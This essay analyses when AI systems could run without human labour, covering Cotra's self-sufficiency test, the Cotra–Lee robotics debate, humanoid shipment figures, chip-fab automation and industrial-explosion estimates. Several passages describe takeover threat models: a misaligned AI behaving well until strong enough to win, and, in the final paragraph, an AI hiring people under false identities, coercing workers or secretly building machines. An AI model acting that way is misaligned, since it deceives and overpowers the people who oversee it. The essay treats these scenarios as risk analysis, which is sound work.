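Slow progress would give people more time, but they could still lose control. Paul Christiano has long expected AI to advance fairly gradually, yet in September 2026 Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* reported that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This is one researcher's judgement, and Semafor doesn't give his reasons.

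Extra time helps only if warnings appear and people act on them. A misaligned AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to win would give no more warning over ten years than over ten months, unless researchers used the time to find better ways to examine it. Companies could also see clear warnings and carry on because their competitors did. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without a sudden jump in ability or a misaligned AI.

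People could lose control of AI research in this way. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI did under only high-level supervision grew by about five percentage points a month. At that rate, the share would reach 100% about 15 months later, and people would not appear to have given up control in any single month. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who take less part in the work lose the chance to spot problems and the expertise to fix them. A company that wanted to take the work back might then lack people who knew how to do it.

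## When could AI systems run without human labour?

Even if AI systems did all AI research, they would still depend on people for chips and electricity. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed a test for the end of that dependence. AI systems would pass if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. An AI that killed everyone before it could pass would also destroy itself, so when AI systems could pass affects how soon AI could cause human extinction and survive it.

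### What would have to run unaided

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra imagines a plague that kills everyone in the first quarter of 2036. Robots would have to keep the power stations and the grid working from the first day, and soon replace failed parts in data centres. Over the following years they would have to mine and refine raw materials, make wafers and chips, and build more robots, including the ones that repair other robots.

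Much of this work happens in places far apart. The IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) puts China's share of the world's silicon, gallium and rare-earth refining at 80–90%. Van de Graaf (2025) notes that one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all the specialised chips used to train the leading models. Globaïa maps about 400 sites in the AI supply chain, from mines to chip factories. Without human crews, AI systems would have to run the ships between these sites themselves or build new refineries near the chip factories.

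To pass the test, AI systems would have to keep today's machinery running and also find new materials when the old sources ran out, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects this to require science that people don't yet have. AI systems could therefore last for decades without people and still fail the test, although an AI might accept decades if it could use them to do the missing research.

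The test also depends on which jobs people have given to AI. If people were still running the power stations when the plague struck, AI systems capable of running every one of them might not be able to build enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work. She thinks AI might be self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will be within ten.

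### Ten years or fifty

Timothy B. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. In his debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, Lee gives a median estimate of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never arrives.

Much of Lee's doubt comes from watching other robots. Six years before the debate, he reported on Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches at George Mason University. They worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company is now far bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere, though he can't think of any major breakthrough they needed. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but he expects it to take years before most taxis are driverless. He thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or more cheap, easily repaired copies.

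Cotra's forecast assumes that companies will automate physical work and software in parallel, and that AI will become much more intelligent in general. Starship was developed without superhuman engineers, so its history may be a poor guide to what would happen if they existed. But people who expect slow change reasonably point out that earlier technologies also inspired forecasts of a sudden boom that never came, as Cotra acknowledges in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

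Lee and Cotra disagree about how much hands limit what robots can do. Robots can already dance, but Lee points out that picking something up without crushing it is harder because it takes exactly the right force. He thinks today's robot hands are far less capable than human ones. Cotra suspects that the AI controlling the robots is the bigger problem, in which case better AI could make existing bodies useful.

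Binder agrees with her. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. These examples show how far good control can make up for a crude hand, but not that a hook could do every job in a chip factory. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

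Durability may be a harder problem. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Lee imagines one whose elbow motor wears out after a week and has to go back to the factory. If each repair took a week and cost $4,000, the robot would do $5,040 worth of work every two weeks and have $1,040 left after the repair. It would then take more than a year to pay for itself, even with free electricity.

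An AI that had outlived humanity could run its robots at a loss, but they would have to do more work between breakdowns than their repairs required. If a robot ran for 168 hours and then needed 20 hours of another robot's labour, repairs would take about 12% of the fleet's working hours. If it needed 200 hours, the fleet would gradually stop working. The AI would also depend on companies having already built the robots, and few would build millions that lost money.

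Lee and Cotra differ on how machines will take over work that is scattered across the economy. Lee expects companies to keep buying specialised machines that do 95–99% of a job and hiring a person for the rest, because a robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and sturdier than one that walks. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of the remaining tasks at about the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. If companies install more and more robots but few humanoids, Lee will see that as a sign that people are still essential, whereas Cotra cares more about whether machines of any kind are taking over more of the work.

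AI might also become self-sufficient without good humanoid robots. Lee compares building a humanoid robot to building a mechanical bird. Aircraft outdo birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to make one that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. He also doubts that ordinary manufacturing can produce anything that heals like a cut finger. Cotra thinks a superintelligence might develop tiny self-copying machines, which would draw on biology instead. Lee thinks the necessary technology could take decades. Nobody has built such a machine, so the timing of this route is the hardest to predict.

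### How many robots there are

Humanoid robots are still rare, but production is growing very fast. The research firm Omdia estimates that manufacturers shipped more than 13,000 in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports over 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 and gives a forecast of more than 50,000 for the year. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives 19,100 for the same half-year and a forecast of 60,000 for the full year.

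The number of doublings needed to reach some much larger output is:

doublings = log₂(target output / starting output)

Going from 10,000 robots a year to 100 million is a 10,000-fold increase, or 13.3 doublings. Starting from the 50,000 expected for 2026, it would take 11 doublings.

| Starting output | Doublings to 100 million a year | Time at one doubling a year | Time at two a year |
|---|---|---|---|
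| 10,000 a year | 13.3 | 13.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 50,000 a year | 11.0 | 11 years | 5.5 years |

By TechNode's figures, shipments in the first half of 2026 were almost four times those of a year earlier, or nearly two doublings. But its forecast of 500,000 robots a year by 2030 implies only about three doublings in the next four years. At that slower pace, production would reach 100 million a year in about 2040. Other forecasts for 2030 or soon after are similar. Morgan Stanley estimates 446,000 a year for China alone by 2030 (Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2026), and Omdia thinks the world total could pass a million in the early 2030s.

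But AI might need far fewer than 100 million robots. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently do the work that keeps AI running. If 30 million people each work 40 hours a week, about 7 million robots could work the same hours by running nonstop. At the pace TechNode's forecast implies, manufacturers would have built that many by about 2034, so the number of robots needed doesn't by itself rule out Cotra's ten years. This calculation assumes, however, that every robot works as well as a person and that none has worn out. Factories that made 100 million robots a year could sustain a billion if each lasted ten years, but only about 8 million if each lasted a month.

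Most of today's humanoid robots don't do the kind of work that keeps AI running. Counterpoint Research finds that over 60% of those shipped in early 2026 went to entertainment, performances, research and the production of training data. Manufacturing took 13%, or about 2,900 robots, and warehouses and logistics took 5%. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%, possibly because it counts robots that companies hire out for shows as commercial. AgiBot, the largest maker, does have groups of robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. Shipment figures don't measure how often the robots break down, which is one of the things Lee most wants to know.

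Nearly all of these robots come from Chinese manufacturers, while several of the leading AI companies are American. According to South China Morning Post's *China's Unitree ships more than 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025* (2026), Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics each shipped only about 150 in 2025. An American AI that needed robots quickly would have few to take over in the United States.

### Chip factories and electricity

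Chip factories are already highly automated, and their owners plan to automate them further. Samsung intends to turn all its plants into "AI autonomous factories" by 2030 and to bring in humanoid robots in stages, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics to Transform All Plants into AI Autonomous Factories by 2030* (2026). In March 2026, a Samsung executive presented a plan for humanoids to inspect equipment in chip plants, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026). SK Hynix, another South Korean maker of memory chips, also aims to have an autonomous factory by 2030.

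"Autonomous" may mean much less here than it does in Cotra's test. Financial News describes an autonomous factory as one that applies AI across all its manufacturing processes, and such a factory could still employ thousands of people. These are also targets for the future. Even a chip factory with no staff would need wafers, chemicals and spare parts from suppliers that employed people.

The plans do help with a question Cotra and Lee left open, whether companies would gain much by removing the people. Lee expects that machines already do most of the routine work and that people stay mainly to fix the machines, so a factory without them might not produce chips much faster. Cotra replies that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and that automation would make it easier to build new factories where experienced workers are scarce. An SK Hynix vice president gives a similar reason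 in Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* (2026), saying that structural limits make it hard for manufacturing to grow as fast as demand. *SK Hynix to build AI‑driven autonomous fab by 2030* (Hornbeck, 2026) links the plan to demand for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use.

If Lee is right about what the remaining staff do, the industry has furthest to go in automating repair. In April 2026 SEMI, a trade association for chip manufacturers and their suppliers, published a white paper on using robots for routine maintenance. It describes the remaining challenge for autonomous factories as "not technology, but interoperability", meaning that equipment, robots and software from different companies have to work together. But a trade association has an incentive to be optimistic, and routine maintenance is easier to automate than repairing a fault nobody has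 seen before. People who can repair such faults often haven't written down what they know. AI could learn some of it on the job, and TrendForce reports that SK Hynix is installing 2,000 Nvidia GPUs at one of its sites to run AI agents and a detailed computer model of the factory.

Electricity limits how fast AI can grow more than it limits whether AI could survive. Van de Graaf calls it AI's first constraint, ahead of chips. Binder estimates that even after AI could do all human work, electricity generation would take about four years to double, because the power industry is already large and needs a lot of capital to expand. But if everyone died, homes and offices would soon stop using most of their electricity. AI systems would then have plenty of generating capacity for a while, if robots could keep the grid stable through the sudden drop in demand and repair it afterwards.

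### Counting the people still needed

Long before AI systems could run without any human labour, they might need only a group of people small enough to coerce or recruit. Cotra and Lee disagree about how small that group could be. Cotra would like someone to map all the jobs AI depends on and track how many people they require.

If the number is now 30 million and halves every year, it would reach 3,000 in about 13 years, or in under seven if it halved twice a year. The arithmetic is the same as for robot production, which also involves a 10,000-fold change.

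Even a highly automated AI industry could need many workers. If machines did 99% of the work that 30 million people do today, 300,000 people could do the rest. But if the industry then grew 100-fold at the same level of automation, it would need 30 million people again. Lee could therefore be right that AI will employ a great many people for decades, even if every individual job becomes almost fully automatic. An AI that took power could also reduce the number of workers needed by keeping only the parts of the industry it needed to survive.

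Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots are common, and nobody knows how hard it would be to replace the few remaining human workers. Companies could partly test this by running a factory or data centre for a month without staff. The test would reveal weekly tasks but not repairs needed once in ten years.

### Robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect an industrial explosion to start after an intelligence explosion and to move more slowly, because thinking is easier to automate than physical work and AI software improves faster than machinery. They estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robot technology perhaps every one to four years.

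In the first stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI tells people how to do physical work. They estimate that the best manual workers produce perhaps two to six times as much as average workers. If AI brought most workers up to that level, improved how companies were run and drew more people into manual jobs, physical output might grow about tenfold. One reader doubts that office workers who lost their jobs would move to factories if they could live on unemployment benefits or a universal income. In this stage, AI would depend on people as much as before.

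Robot factories come next. The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that with abundant AI labour and existing physical technology, the number of robots able to copy themselves could double in about a year. The growth rate would then double after every one to five doublings of the stock, as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply.

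Those ranges make a large difference. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, which would take ten years at a constant growth rate. If the growth rate doubled after every five doublings, the increase would take 7.5 years. If it doubled after every three, the increase would take about 5.4 years. If it doubled after each one, the increase would take about two years, and the tenth doubling would take about 17 hours. That is faster than fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days. Davidson and Hadshar use fruit flies to suggest an upper limit on speed, which very small machines might approach in their third stage.

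Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026) arrives at a similar starting speed by another method. It uses US government records of what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its own equipment. After allowing for costlier mining and for construction delays, Binder finds that such an economy could double every nine months to 1.2 years if it reinvested everything, or every 1.2 to 2.2 years with a plausible amount of consumption. Both estimates assume that AI can already do the work, so they can't show whether Cotra or Lee is right about when that will be.

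Readers of both analyses have objected that something other than labour would run short. One points out that a solar panel can't power the making of another until it has repaid the energy used to make it, which takes about a year with today's silicon panels. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* answers that people build panels to last for decades. Thin panels designed to last one year, with storage and 1,000 km of power lines, could repay their energy in about ten days, but they would need a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale.

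Binder argues that even the soaring raw material prices others expect would do little to slow growth, because mining makes up only about 1% of output. Chips may be a more serious limit. A reader of *Part 1* argues that money alone might not be enough to expand such a complex industry, which also has long lead times. Binder is sceptical, since chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy would need, but he says he hasn't examined the question in detail. Chip supply matters a great deal for self-sufficiency, because AI systems need chips even if the rest of the economy could grow without many more of them.

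Some readers think Davidson and Hadshar are too cautious. They expect a superintelligence to skip clumsy robots and build tiny machines instead, or to breed large biological robots that multiply as fast as insects. Another reader asks who would buy all the cars if the economy doubled every month. Factory output could keep growing without ordinary customers, since states in an arms race could take any number of weapons, but growth on this scale would still have to serve somebody's purpose.

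The person who reposted Moorhouse's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely one is. That seems fair. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of nine counterarguments, similarly finds explosive growth plausible if AI can replace most human labour, but finds no grounds for high confidence.

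### How far software could get ahead

Companies have to build each robot separately, however good the software is. If AI became superhuman at the end of 2026, the figures above suggest there would be about 70,000 recently built humanoids, a hundredth of the 7 million in the earlier calculation. Reaching 7 million would take 6.6 doublings, or nearly seven years if the number doubled every year, even if each robot worked perfectly from the start. To get there in two years, manufacturers would have to double the number about every three and a half months.

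Cotra expects AI to outperform the best human experts at all computer-based work, probably in the early 2030s. It could then direct people to build robots for it, and she thinks AI might be doing all the work of making more AI within another year or two. If she is right that control is the main weakness of today's robots, one software update could make every existing robot more useful. AI could also design machines that don't need hands, such as Binder's example of a robot with tools fixed directly to its arm. Since humanoid robots use many of the same kinds of parts as cars, car manufacturers might switch some of their production to robots.

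Some of the delay would remain however capable the designers were. An engineer who wants to know whether a robot's new elbow joint lasts a year can wait a year or try to wear it out faster in a test rig. Running 1,000 robots for a week gives a total of 19 years of use, which would expose frequent random faults but not the effects of twelve months of dirt and metal fatigue on a joint. Better simulations would help, but engineers would have to check them against joints that had really aged.

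The fastest route also relies on people to build the first generations of robots. A government that wanted new factories might supply land, workers and electricity, as the American government does in *AI 2027*. An AI without that help would have to hire people under a false identity, force them to work, or find a way to build its first machines in a small laboratory. An AI might equip a workshop by hiring people secretly, but building millions of robots would require so many motors, batteries and workers that suppliers and governments would probably notice.
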